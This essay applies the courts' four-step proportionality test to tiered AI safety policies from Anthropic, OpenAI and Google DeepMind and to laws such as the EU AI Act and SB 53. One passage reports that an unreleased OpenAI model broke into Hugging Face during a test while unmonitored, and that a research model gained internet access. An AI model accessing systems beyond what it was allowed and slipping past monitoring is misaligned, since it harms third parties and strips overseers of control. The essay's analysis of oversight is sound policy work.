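# Legal proportionality as a test for tiered AI safeguards

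## The four-step test and where it comes from

Proportionality is a test that courts in many countries apply when a government restricts someone's rights. The judge asks what the restriction is for, whether it serves that purpose, whether a milder one would have worked as well, and whether the gain justifies the burden. The method began in German administrative law. *Proportionality Balancing and Global Constitutionalism* (Stone Sweet and Mathews, 2008) reports that by the end of the 1990s almost every effective system of constitutional justice had adopted its main tenets, with the partial exception of the United States.

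Developers of advanced AI and the officials who regulate them now talk about proportionality too. Many of them use tiered safeguards, which grow stricter as a model reaches higher levels of capability or risk. The trigger is often a capability threshold, a described level of ability such as being able to give serious help to someone building a biological weapon. People who write such schemes often call them proportionate, but they seldom go through the steps that a court would. The question is whether they could use a test built for courts to discipline AI safeguards that grow with capability.

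### The four questions

The model wording comes from Lord Reed, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, in *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013), a case about sanctions on an Iranian bank. He was in the minority on the result, but UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) singled out his dissent as especially instructive on the scope of the test, and English judges have gone on using his questions, for instance in *Dalston Projects Ltd v Secretary of State for Transport*, which vLex reproduces. In slightly plainer words, with the name of each step added, they are:

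1. Legitimate aim: is the objective important enough to justify limiting a protected right?
2. Suitability: is the measure rationally connected to that objective?
3. Necessity: could the government have used a less intrusive measure without unacceptably compromising the objective?
4. Balancing: do the measure's effects on the people it restricts outweigh the importance of the objective, to the extent that the measure will contribute to it?

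The qualification at the end of the fourth question means that only the part of a danger that a rule removes counts in the rule's favor, even if the whole danger is enormous.

Stone Sweet and Mathews retell a Prussian case from 1886 that illustrates the first three steps. The police ordered a landowner to remove a post at the edge of his property because it endangered the public. The order passes the first two steps because preventing accidents is a legitimate aim and removing the post would serve it. It fails the third because lighting the post after dark was enough to remove the danger, and the court held that the police could require only that.

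If nobody could have supplied a lamp, removal would have been the mildest measure that worked. The judge would then have had to ask the fourth question: how many people would stumble over the post, how badly would they be hurt, and what would the owner lose if it were removed? The Prussian court never had to ask this, and German courts took about another seventy years to make it a settled part of the test.

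### From police law to constitutional law

The ideas behind the test are older than the courts that enforced them. In the late eighteenth century, German jurists were trying to define the limits of *Polizeirecht*, or police law, which then covered nearly everything the state did to promote welfare, morality and safety. Günther Heinrich von Berg wrote that the police power may go no further than its own goals require. Carl Gottlieb Svarez, in lectures to the Prussian crown prince, added that competing goods must be weighed. He held that the state may demand a sacrifice from an individual only for a weightier good of the whole, and that "the natural freedom must prevail" as long as the difference in weight is not obvious.

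Svarez's advice to a future king to restrain himself was not legally binding, and no German state had a court that reviewed administrative acts until Baden created one in 1863, followed by Prussia in 1875. But Svarez had also drafted the Prussian General Law of 1794, which made the police responsible for taking "the necessary measures" for public peace, security and order. In the 1880s, Prussia's new Higher Administrative Court began to treat the word "necessary" as a limit. In the same year as the case of the post, it ruled that the police could not close a whole shop because the owner was distributing brandy without a licence, since the rest of the business was lawful.

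These courts mostly enforced the necessity step, and two cases from 1929 show what necessity alone allows. Both concerned a provision that let ordinary citizens detain fleeing suspects. In Hamburg, a motorist wrongly thought an oncoming driver was misusing his headlights and steered into the other car's path to make it stop. The court asked whether so dangerous an act was proportionate to the interest in catching the wrongdoer. In Jena, a hunter shot and wounded a fleeing trespasser. That court refused to weigh interests and held the shooting lawful because the hunter had no milder way of stopping the man.

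A test that ends at necessity allows results like the one in Jena. Rupprecht Krauss made the general objection in a 1953 dissertation that if necessity is the only measure, a negligible public interest can justify a severe infringement. Peter Lerche added in 1961 that officials can present any measure as necessary if they define its purpose broadly enough. Lerche's point applies to AI almost unchanged. A developer whose stated aim is to reduce catastrophic risk as far as possible will find almost every safeguard necessary, while one that aims to stay at an "acceptable" level of risk, which it sets itself, can reject most of them as unnecessary.

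Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (the BVerfG) separated balancing from necessity for the first time in the Pharmacy judgment, the BVerfG's *Apotheken-decision* (1958). A law on pharmacies allowed a new one to open only if the public interest called for it and if it would not undermine the economic basis of the pharmacies nearby. The court sorted restrictions on a profession into levels:

- Rules about how people practise need only sensible considerations of the common good.
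- Personal entry requirements, such as training, must not be out of proportion to the goal of proper practice.
- Entry conditions that an applicant cannot influence, such as whether the town already has enough pharmacies, are in general lawful only against "provable or highly probable" severe dangers to a community interest of paramount importance.

The legislature may move up to the next level only if it can show, with high probability, that lawful means at the level below cannot deal with the danger effectively. The court also openly suspected that limits on entry serve to protect incumbents from competition. It held that only freedom to open a pharmacy, without objective limits on admission, was compatible with the constitution (eighth headnote, reproduced on juraexamen.info).

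The Pharmacy judgment's tiers work differently from those of an AI policy, although the shared structure makes it a tempting model for AI safeguards. Under the judgment, a harsher restriction needs stronger proof of danger, whereas in an AI policy a more capable model triggers a harsher restriction. Combining the two would require the best evidence for the strictest safeguards, at capability levels where nobody has yet seen the harm. A judge who insisted on provable or highly probable danger would strike down most measures against a remote catastrophe, meaning a harm that is very severe, improbable or of unknown probability, and without direct precedent. The 1958 court was dealing with the choice of a profession, so its standard of proof does not transfer automatically to other rights, but the tension between strict safeguards and limited evidence does.

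After 1958 the test expanded quickly in Germany. The constitutional court announced in 1965 that proportionality had constitutional status, and in 1968 that it bound all public authorities. The court said little about where the principle came from. Dieter Grimm, a former judge of the court, remarked that the court introduced it "as if it could be taken for granted".

Lord Reed's questions descend from the best-known form of the test in the common-law world, which the Supreme Court of Canada set out in *R. v. Oakes* (1986). The police had charged a man with possessing a narcotic for the purpose of trafficking. A statute presumed that anyone who possessed a narcotic meant to traffic in it, unless the accused proved otherwise. The court accepted that curbing the drug trade was important enough to override a right. But the law failed the next step because it was irrational to infer from a small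 quantity that the holder intended to sell, so the outcome did not depend on balancing.

*Oakes* also set out the sequence as a checklist and stated who carries the burden of proof. It required a law to impair the right "as little as possible", but within months the same court was allowing legislatures a reasonable margin in place of a precise line, according to a Simon Fraser University summary of the case law. *Section 1*, Department of Justice Canada's guide to the Charter provision behind the test, states that a government must now show that no less restrictive means would achieve the objective "in a real and substantial manner". The guide lists only one case in which the Supreme Court found that a measure passed every earlier step but failed at the final balancing.

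EU law made proportionality binding on EU measures in general, including technical regulation. Its courts usually drop the separate question about the aim and ask whether a measure is suitable, necessary and balanced. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) apply this version to AI in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. Several of them work at the European AI Office, which can require providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate those models for systemic risk. They score each possible evaluation on how much it reveals about a risk and how much it burdens the provider. Suitability sets a minimum for how much an evaluation must reveal. Necessity rules out an evaluation if another reveals at least as much about the risk with less burden. Balancing means choosing from the remaining options, which form a frontier between the two measures.

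Their account also shows how much the default has changed since Svarez, who favored freedom when the weights were unclear. In the EU version, a measure is balanced unless its burden *clearly* outweighs its benefit, and regulators have some discretion where the assessment is complex and technical, so an unclear case now favors the measure. The weights are nearly always unclear for a remote catastrophe, so the choice of default may decide the case in advance.

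### Who must justify what

A proportionality case has two stages. The claimant must first show that a measure limits a right, or the inquiry ends. The government must then justify the limit. In Canada it must do so on the balance of probabilities, generally with cogent evidence, although Department of Justice Canada notes that reason and logic may suffice where scientific evidence is inconclusive or impossible to produce. This exception matters for AI because much of the evidence about extreme harms is inconclusive or can't be produced.

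The judge then decides whether the measure is in fact proportionate, however carefully the government considered it. In *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025), a case about sanctions on a businessman, the UK Supreme Court said the trial judge had gone wrong by leaning towards asking only whether the government's analysis was rational. Courts still give weight to the government's view, for two reasons given in the judgment: its relative expertise and its democratic accountability. Ministers have both on national security, so courts allow them a wide margin of judgment. But they have no such advantage in judging how hard the sanctions hit the businessman's family, so the court can assess that evidence for itself.

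### Too much restriction and too little protection

The test as described so far only limits what the state may do. Many legal systems also give the state a duty to protect people from harm by others, which it can breach by doing too little. The German Constitutional Court derived such a duty from the right to life in its first abortion judgment, in 1975. In its second, in 1993, it used the term *Untermaßverbot* (a ban on too little protection) as the counterpart of the older *Übermaßverbot* (the ban on excess).

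Both limits apply to the post on the boundary. The owner can complain that an order to remove it goes too far, and a passer-by who breaks a leg in the dark can complain that the police did nothing. If the owner wins, the court annuls the order. If the passer-by wins, the court can find that protection fell below a minimum, but it normally leaves the authorities to choose how to meet that minimum, since a lamp, a fence or removal might each have been enough. Courts therefore tend to review claims of too little protection less strictly than claims of excessive interference.

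For AI, this means that the same rule can be challenged as too strict or too lax. A strict limit on releasing a model burdens its developer and the people who would have used it, while a lax one puts at risk people who may never have heard of the model. Mougan and colleagues warn that, without a method for judging proportionality, regulation may turn out "insufficiently protective or unduly burdensome". Industry complaints about disproportionate rules are usually only about undue burdens.

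### When a company writes its own rule

When a regulator orders a developer to run an evaluation, the situation fits the classical structure, in which a public body imposes a burden, the company bears it, and a judge can decide between them. Under a voluntary safety policy, by contrast, the developer sets limits mostly on itself (though users also lose something when a model refuses them) and judges its own compliance, while third parties bear most of the risk if the limits are too weak.

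This disrupts the steps in different ways. The necessity step favours the milder measure because it protects a person on whom someone else has imposed a burden. When a developer applies the test to itself, the milder measure is also the cheaper one, and the developer decides whether it works equally well. The burden of justification is also misplaced, because nobody has to justify limiting themselves. The developer needs to justify the residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, because it imposes that risk on people who never agreed to it. A version of the test fit for companies probably has to start by treating outsiders' exposure to that risk as the burden that the developer must justify.

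That is a departure from the law. Constitutional rights mainly bind states. German law goes further than most. Since the *Lüth* ruling of 1958, civil judges have had to read private law in the light of constitutional rights and balance those rights against other interests when private parties sue each other, but a judge still does the balancing. The usual case for deference also applies only in part. A developer can claim expertise because it often knows more about its model than any outsider, but it has no democratic mandate and has a financial interest in the answer.

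Self-assessment can still be useful. Stone Sweet and Mathews describe how German legislators systematically examine the proportionality of their own bills, but those legislators know that a court can annul the result. A voluntary AI policy is closer to what Svarez presented to the crown prince, which was a sound principle with no one to enforce it, and Prussian landowners waited most of a century for the court that let them keep their posts.

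## Tiered safeguards for advanced AI and where they stand

Tiered safeguards consist of if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model crosses a capability threshold. They are attractive because people who disagree about how dangerous AI will become can still agree on what a developer should do when a particular ability appears.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, presents its commitments as a table in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026, lists each threshold in its own row, with the company's plan and a recommendation for the whole industry. One row covers AI that automates research, including research on AI itself.

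Anthropic treats this threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, so that two years' worth of progress happens in one. For example, if developers triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms in a normal year, a ninefold gain, doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year. For the second case, the pace must also be double the fastest extended progress Anthropic has seen without much help from AI, automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the change, and the trend must look likely to speed up further.

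If the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to complete ambitious security research, log and analyze all critical development activity, test its models' alignment systematically, and become better at breaking its own safeguards than the outside testers it pays. Its recommendation for the industry is much more demanding. A developer should make a "strong argument" that using or stealing the model would not make any insider, including the chief executive, or even a team backed by a leading state significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, and that the model itself is unlikely to cause one.

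Anthropic's plan is mostly a list of work, while the recommendation describes a result. The necessity step of the proportionality test needs a stated result to compare measures by. An outsider can check whether Anthropic did the listed work, but the plan doesn't specify how much protection that work has to provide.

### From a promise to pause to a published plan

The split between plan and recommendation is new. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's RSP, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, as Williams and Freund recount in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks.

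Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in October 2024, separated the thresholds from the safeguards they triggered. It also replaced tests fixed in advance with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was still far enough from a threshold. The 2.x versions called for safeguards "proportional to the nature and extent" of a model's risks, and Anthropic (2026) describes good risk governance as "proportional, iterative, and exportable" in its log of changes to the policy. The 2.x wording is narrower than the legal idea of proportionality, because a court compares a burden with a gain, while the 2.x wording compares protection with danger and leaves out those who bear the burden of the protection.

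Some of the changes did rest on reasoning a judge would recognize. Version 2.2, of May 2025, narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that the main danger at that level was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards across the board, was more likely to cause this than a theft. It also argued that few employees would be capable of stealing the model. On that view, the stricter standard would have added little protection. The argument may well be right, but Anthropic did not have to persuade anyone outside the company.

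Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, of February 24, 2026, was a complete rewrite. It removed language describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". This also removed the implied promise to pause. Security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model became a recommendation for the industry. Existing protections stayed in place.

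Anthropic gave two reasons. The first was that if one developer stops while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This kind of reasoning depends on marginal risk, the risk one developer's model adds to what other available models already pose. The second was that the old policy gave Anthropic a motive to overlook danger, since declaring a threshold crossed could trigger very costly safeguards or a halt.

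How much Anthropic gave up is debatable, because the old promise already allowed an exception. In version 1.0, the exception applied only in an "extreme emergency". Version 2.0 widened it to cover a competitor that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. In Williams and Freund's view, the starting point changed. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. Now it starts from weaker ones and will raise them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The default shifted in the same way between Svarez and EU law, but here the new default was chosen by the party that stood to gain most from it.

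Under the current text, Anthropic will delay development in two situations. In the first, it has a model past the automated-research threshold, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety and Anthropic can't yet match it. Version 3.1 added in April 2026 that the company remains free to pause in other cases.

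In exchange, version 3.0 introduced a public roadmap of safety goals, explicitly not "hard commitments", and Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. Each report must state the residual risk for each kind of threat and explain whether the benefits justify it. This requirement is the closest the policy comes to the court's fourth step, although Anthropic does the weighing. In Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), the chapter on misaligned models presents its argument as a chain of numbered claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and then lists ways the argument could fail. The word "proportional" now appears only once in the policy, in a rule about corrective action when staff report a breach.

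Williams and Freund at first viewed the rewrite rather negatively but came to see it more positively, because they think an honest statement of limits is better than a promise nobody will keep. They seem right about candor, but the change is less comforting for people exposed to the risk, who now have a better description of how much risk they bear but no longer have a stated maximum.

### A threshold met by forecast

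In a filing for its stock market listing on November 10, 2026, Anthropic declared that the automated-research threshold had been met (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The company explained that the finding reflected how fast it was advancing in general and what it thought later models would do, and did not depend on anything it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, the technical report on its newest model had concluded that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

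The policy allows this, because Anthropic may "observe or expect" a doubling. There is good reason to count expectations, since the research behind a benchmark result is months old by the time the benchmark shows faster progress. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw the private data behind the August report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated that the private figures implied a speedup of 1.97 times, just short of the required 2, and most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards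 "not crossed".

The German judges in the Pharmacy case required a "provable or highly probable" danger before they would allow the harshest restriction. Anthropic acted on a forecast, but the consequences were mild. It had launched the planned security projects by April. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it had also finished the work on breaking its own safeguards on October 6, almost three months ahead of schedule. The declaration is consistent with the company's argument that lighter consequences make it easier to admit that a threshold has been crossed, but it doesn't prove the argument, since the models also became much more capable between February and November. The lighter consequences also meant that Anthropic could cross one of the most serious thresholds in its policy without having to stop anything.

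### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability levels, High and Critical, in three areas: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open up unprecedented new ones. High models need sufficient safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development because they could do damage before they are released.

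In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level of cyber ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reported that the company was pausing some of the work. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* stated that the model meets the threshold. Given suitable tools and access, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, all without human direction. No earlier OpenAI model had received that designation. OpenAI therefore restricted itself for several weeks because it couldn't rule out a danger, which is a much lower standard of proof than the one it met in September.

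By then OpenAI was already rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, attributes this to Astra and to an unreleased model that had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test. OpenAI was not monitoring the unreleased model because it had underestimated the model's abilities. The company paused training for about two weeks and made a new kind of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs. The new system checks every token, a small unit of text that a model processes, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. It adds roughly 20% to the computing bill.

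That percentage is useful because developers rarely publish how much of a burden a safeguard imposes, and little of the necessity or balancing analysis is possible without that information. The breach also exposes a weakness in the "if", since a threshold protects people only when the developer tests for the ability in time and doesn't underestimate the result.

OpenAI paused again from September 20 to October 1, this time halting training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the rules the company now follows, which require safety cases (evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough) and a review before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release.

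Google DeepMind's thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, mark the point at which a model, without mitigations, may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, sets them for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the acceleration or automation of AI research. It takes a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. The Anthropic and OpenAI schemes have no separate threshold for manipulation, so the three companies disagree about which abilities call for a tier.

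### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded the frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025. It used 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries, grouped under four headings: identifying risks, analyzing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

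The grades measure documents rather than conduct, and they depend on how closely one thinks an AI developer should resemble, say, a nuclear plant operator. They also predate the events of 2026. The study found that nearly every framework fails to put a number on the risk the company is willing to tolerate. Without a stated tolerance, a safeguard has no defined goal, so nobody can tell whether a milder one would achieve it. Lerche's complaint about purposes applies here too. The study also found that companies generally don't specify the capability level at which they would pause development.

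### Rules with legal force

Lawmakers have drawn on the company frameworks. The EU's AI Act (2024) contains two sets of tiers, one of which sorts AI systems by use. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, puts heavy duties on high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, requires disclosure for chatbots and deepfakes, and leaves most other uses alone.

The other set covers general-purpose models. Every provider must provide some documentation, with exceptions for open-source models. If a model carries "systemic risk", its provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10^25 computing operations, though a provider can argue that its model is an exception. The amount of computation is a crude measure of danger, but a company knows it before it knows what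 the model can do. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU's Code of Practice for these models (2025) is voluntary, but a company can use it to show that it complies with the Act. Its safety chapter requires signatories to define tiers for each systemic risk based on what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. Signatories may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. Anthropic removed this kind of condition from its own policy in February, but the Code, which it signed in 2025, still contains one. Each company writes its own criteria for "acceptable" but has to justify them, and a regulator can ask questions. The Code's recitals invoke both proportionality and precaution.

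California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets no tiers of its own. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, which thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, takes the same approach, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The bill that New York's legislature first passed would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm,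 but the final version, negotiated with the governor, dropped the ban.

Unlike a voluntary policy, both state laws hold a company to its written commitments, but they also give it a reason to put fewer commitments in writing. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance document for its statutory duties, as Williams and Freund note, so its aspirations are now in a different document from the commitments it can be fined for breaking.

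The only federal safeguards are voluntary commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading developers signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Reuters reported on December 3 that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls to follow by January 31, 2027. These commitments apply to a company once it signs, whether or not its models cross a threshold. The federal government also acted without tiers in June 2026, when it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for several weeks.

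### Slowing the whole field

Since the autumn of 2026, the leading companies have also talked about the speed of development itself. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that capabilities should improve more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. The company's October roadmap set January 15, 2027 as the date for a policy framework on the pace of development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

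In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. Anthropic has started to apply some of this to itself. It has paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to secure the model against theft and improve its alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). It will also try waiting 14 days after training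 each model that "advances the frontier" before using that model in research on more capable successors.

These restraints are heavier than any in the company's column of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Amodei presented the training delay as a proactive choice, not a response to an incident or a credible fear of one. That may be good judgment, but without a stated trigger, outsiders can't tell whether six weeks was too long or far too short. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), who has followed these policies closely, considers even the best practice Anthropic holds up for others to copy "woefully inadequate".

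OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also published a proposal that day. They want developers to agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). This industry-wide if-then commitment would address Anthropic's complaint that a developer can't wait alone. It requires a measure that every company accepts, and OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily game it.

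## Aim and suitability: what a safeguard is for and whether it helps

Altman, Brockman and Kaplan disagree about how to measure a limit on AI progress. A judge applying the proportionality test would first ask what the limit is for.

Governments seldom lose at this step. Legislatures may decide which problems matter, and a competent lawyer can present almost any law as serving a worthwhile aim. When governments do lose, it is usually because the constitution forbids the aim or because they thought of it afterwards. The Supreme Court of Canada dealt with both in *R. v. Big M Drug Mart* (1985), after a Calgary store opened on a Sunday in breach of the Lord's Day Act. The court found that Parliament had passed the Act to compel observance of the Christian Sabbath, an aim that freedom of religion rules out. It also refused to let the government defend the Act as a way of giving workers a common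 day of rest, because that had not been its purpose.

Few aims are more legitimate than preventing mass-casualty attacks, so most AI safeguards would pass the first step quickly. But this gives the people who write safeguards little reason to define their aim precisely, which makes the later steps harder to apply. Suppose a developer states its aim only as "safety" and is choosing between a filter that refuses dangerous biology questions and a rule that only vetted laboratories may use the model. Both are suitable because both contribute to safety. The filter is milder, but nobody can tell whether it works equally well because the developer hasn't said how much protection is enough. At the balancing step, the developer then has to weigh what the excluded users lose against a gain it hasn't defined.

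### Naming an ability or naming a risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares capability thresholds with risk thresholds, which are defined by a probability and a size of harm. Under its template, the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points.

Other industries already set numerical limits on risk. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. At that rate, a fleet flying 50 million hours a year would have one such failure every 20 years on average. The British nuclear regulator treats a member of the public's annual risk of death from any one plant as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

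Under the proportionality test, a risk threshold sets an aim by specifying how much risk a developer may leave in place. A capability threshold is only a trigger for action. Capability alone does not determine the remaining risk, since a very capable model with excellent safeguards may be less dangerous than a weaker model with none.

Koessler and colleagues still want developers to keep capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are highly unreliable and a company that has to stay below a risk limit has a motive to produce a low estimate. They recommend setting a risk threshold first and then building a risk model, a map of the paths that lead to harm. The risk model helps the company find the capability at which risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring it back down. The company then bases its decisions mainly on the capability threshold, which evaluators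 can test more easily. One benefit is that the company commits to a level of acceptable risk before it has a finished AI model it wants to sell. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to set the risk threshold.

Anthropic's recommendations for the industry include a test of whether anyone becomes "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. This is a risk threshold without a number, and Koessler and colleagues note that regulators in other fields very rarely leave the number out.

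Testing for a capability is hard, and Anthropic had to go back to the aim of one of its thresholds to work out what the threshold meant. In its July revision, it admitted that its threshold for automated research "has proven difficult to operationalize". Staff had asked whether a model would cross it if AI progress were steady or slowing, but still much faster than it would have been without AI tools. Anthropic decided it would not, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, and a steady trend might simply continue.

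### One threshold rewritten as an aim

Anthropic's row on known chemical and biological weapons shows what is missing and how someone could supply it. A model crosses the threshold if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The company plans to keep protections at least as strong as its present ones, including filters, access controls and constant testing for jailbreaks. A testable aim might read:

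> Access to this model, through the company's products or through theft, must not add more than 1 in 100,000 to the probability that, in any given year, a person or small team without specialist training kills more than 1,000 people with a chemical or biological weapon. The baseline is a world that had only the AI models of 2023.

The figures of 1,000 deaths and 1 in 100,000 are placeholders, and choosing the real numbers is a political decision. The 2023 baseline comes from Anthropic, which uses that year in the neighboring row, on novel weapons, to define what a well-funded team would have needed a rare human specialist for.

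Suppose that 20 such groups make a serious attempt in a typical year, and that the model without safeguards would raise each group's chance of success by 1 in 10,000. Together that adds a risk of about 1 in 500. To reduce the added risk to 1 in 100,000, the safeguards have to cut it by a factor of 200, so no more than one group in 200 may get the help it wants. Testers can roughly check whether the safeguards meet that limit by paying skilled people to try to get past them. If 200 groups were trying, the limit would be one in 2,000.

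Nobody knows the true values of the inputs, and a tenfold error in any of them produces a tenfold error in the answer. A judge might reasonably refuse to decide a case on such a figure alone.

 But people on both sides could at least argue about the same number, and they could tell when a milder safeguard was good enough.

The baseline matters as much as the limit. If the baseline were today's world, in which rivals may already offer equally capable models, even a model without safeguards might add almost no risk and so meet the aim.

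### Some contribution, consistently pursued

Germany's Constitutional Court considers a measure suitable if it can further the aim, even if it doesn't solve the problem or isn't the best measure available. A rule that removes a tenth of a danger passes this test, although only that tenth counts in its favor at the balancing step.

Whether a measure helps still depends on which aim it serves. One example is Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated how far such steps would postpone dangerous capabilities, using a model he shares with his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The training delay would postpone them by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues in the meantime, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's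 14-day wait before using a new model for research would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, if the company kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress. These medians come from wide distributions, but the gap between the two measures is large.

The six-week delay therefore does little to slow AI down. But Anthropic wanted the time mainly for security and alignment work, and six more weeks could help with both. Lotz reported that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That describes how much Anthropic gave up by delaying, which counts as a burden under the test.

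EU law adds a stricter requirement. The Court of Justice accepts a national restriction on free movement only if the state pursues its aim "in a consistent and systematic manner". *Consistency and Coherence as Conditions for Justification of Member State Measures*, an article in the *Common Market Law Review*, explains this to mean that nothing may work against achieving the aim. In *Gambelli* (2003), Italy had prosecuted people who passed bets to a British bookmaker, and it defended the law as a way to limit gambling. The court held that a state can't rely on that aim while its own authorities encourage people to play lotteries that profit the treasury. In *Hartlauer* (2009), Austria had refused permission for new dental clinics on the ground that the area had enough dentists. The court found this inconsistent because group practices offering the same services could open without any such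 check.

Several AI safeguards might not meet this requirement. If a developer wants to prevent AI-driven cyberattacks but applies its safeguards only at release, they don't cover unreleased models like the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's pause on general releases, which Eadicicco reported, can reduce misuse by customers. It does much less to prevent sabotage by a misaligned model, because Anthropic expects that danger to arise first in systems that AI companies use heavily in-house. California reserves its heaviest duties for developers with high revenue, although a smaller company's model could be just as dangerous. The state could reply that few small companies can afford very large training runs, and a court would probably accept that argument as long as it remained true.

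### The bank that Britain singled out

The best-known British case on this point is the UK Supreme Court's *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* (2013), the source of Lord Reed's four questions. The Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 let the Treasury act against foreign businesses if it reasonably believed that weapons development in their country posed a significant risk to Britain. The Treasury could require British financial firms to make extra checks on a business, monitor it more closely, report on it regularly or stop dealing with it. The Act required any such measure to be proportionate to the risk.

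In October 2009 the Treasury chose the harshest option and ordered the whole British financial sector to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian commercial bank, and with an Iranian shipping line. The bank had issued about $11 billion in letters of credit in the year to March 2009, roughly a quarter of them for business that went through the United Kingdom. It estimated that it lost about $25 million a year in revenue, and it could no longer draw on €183 million deposited with its part-owned London subsidiary.

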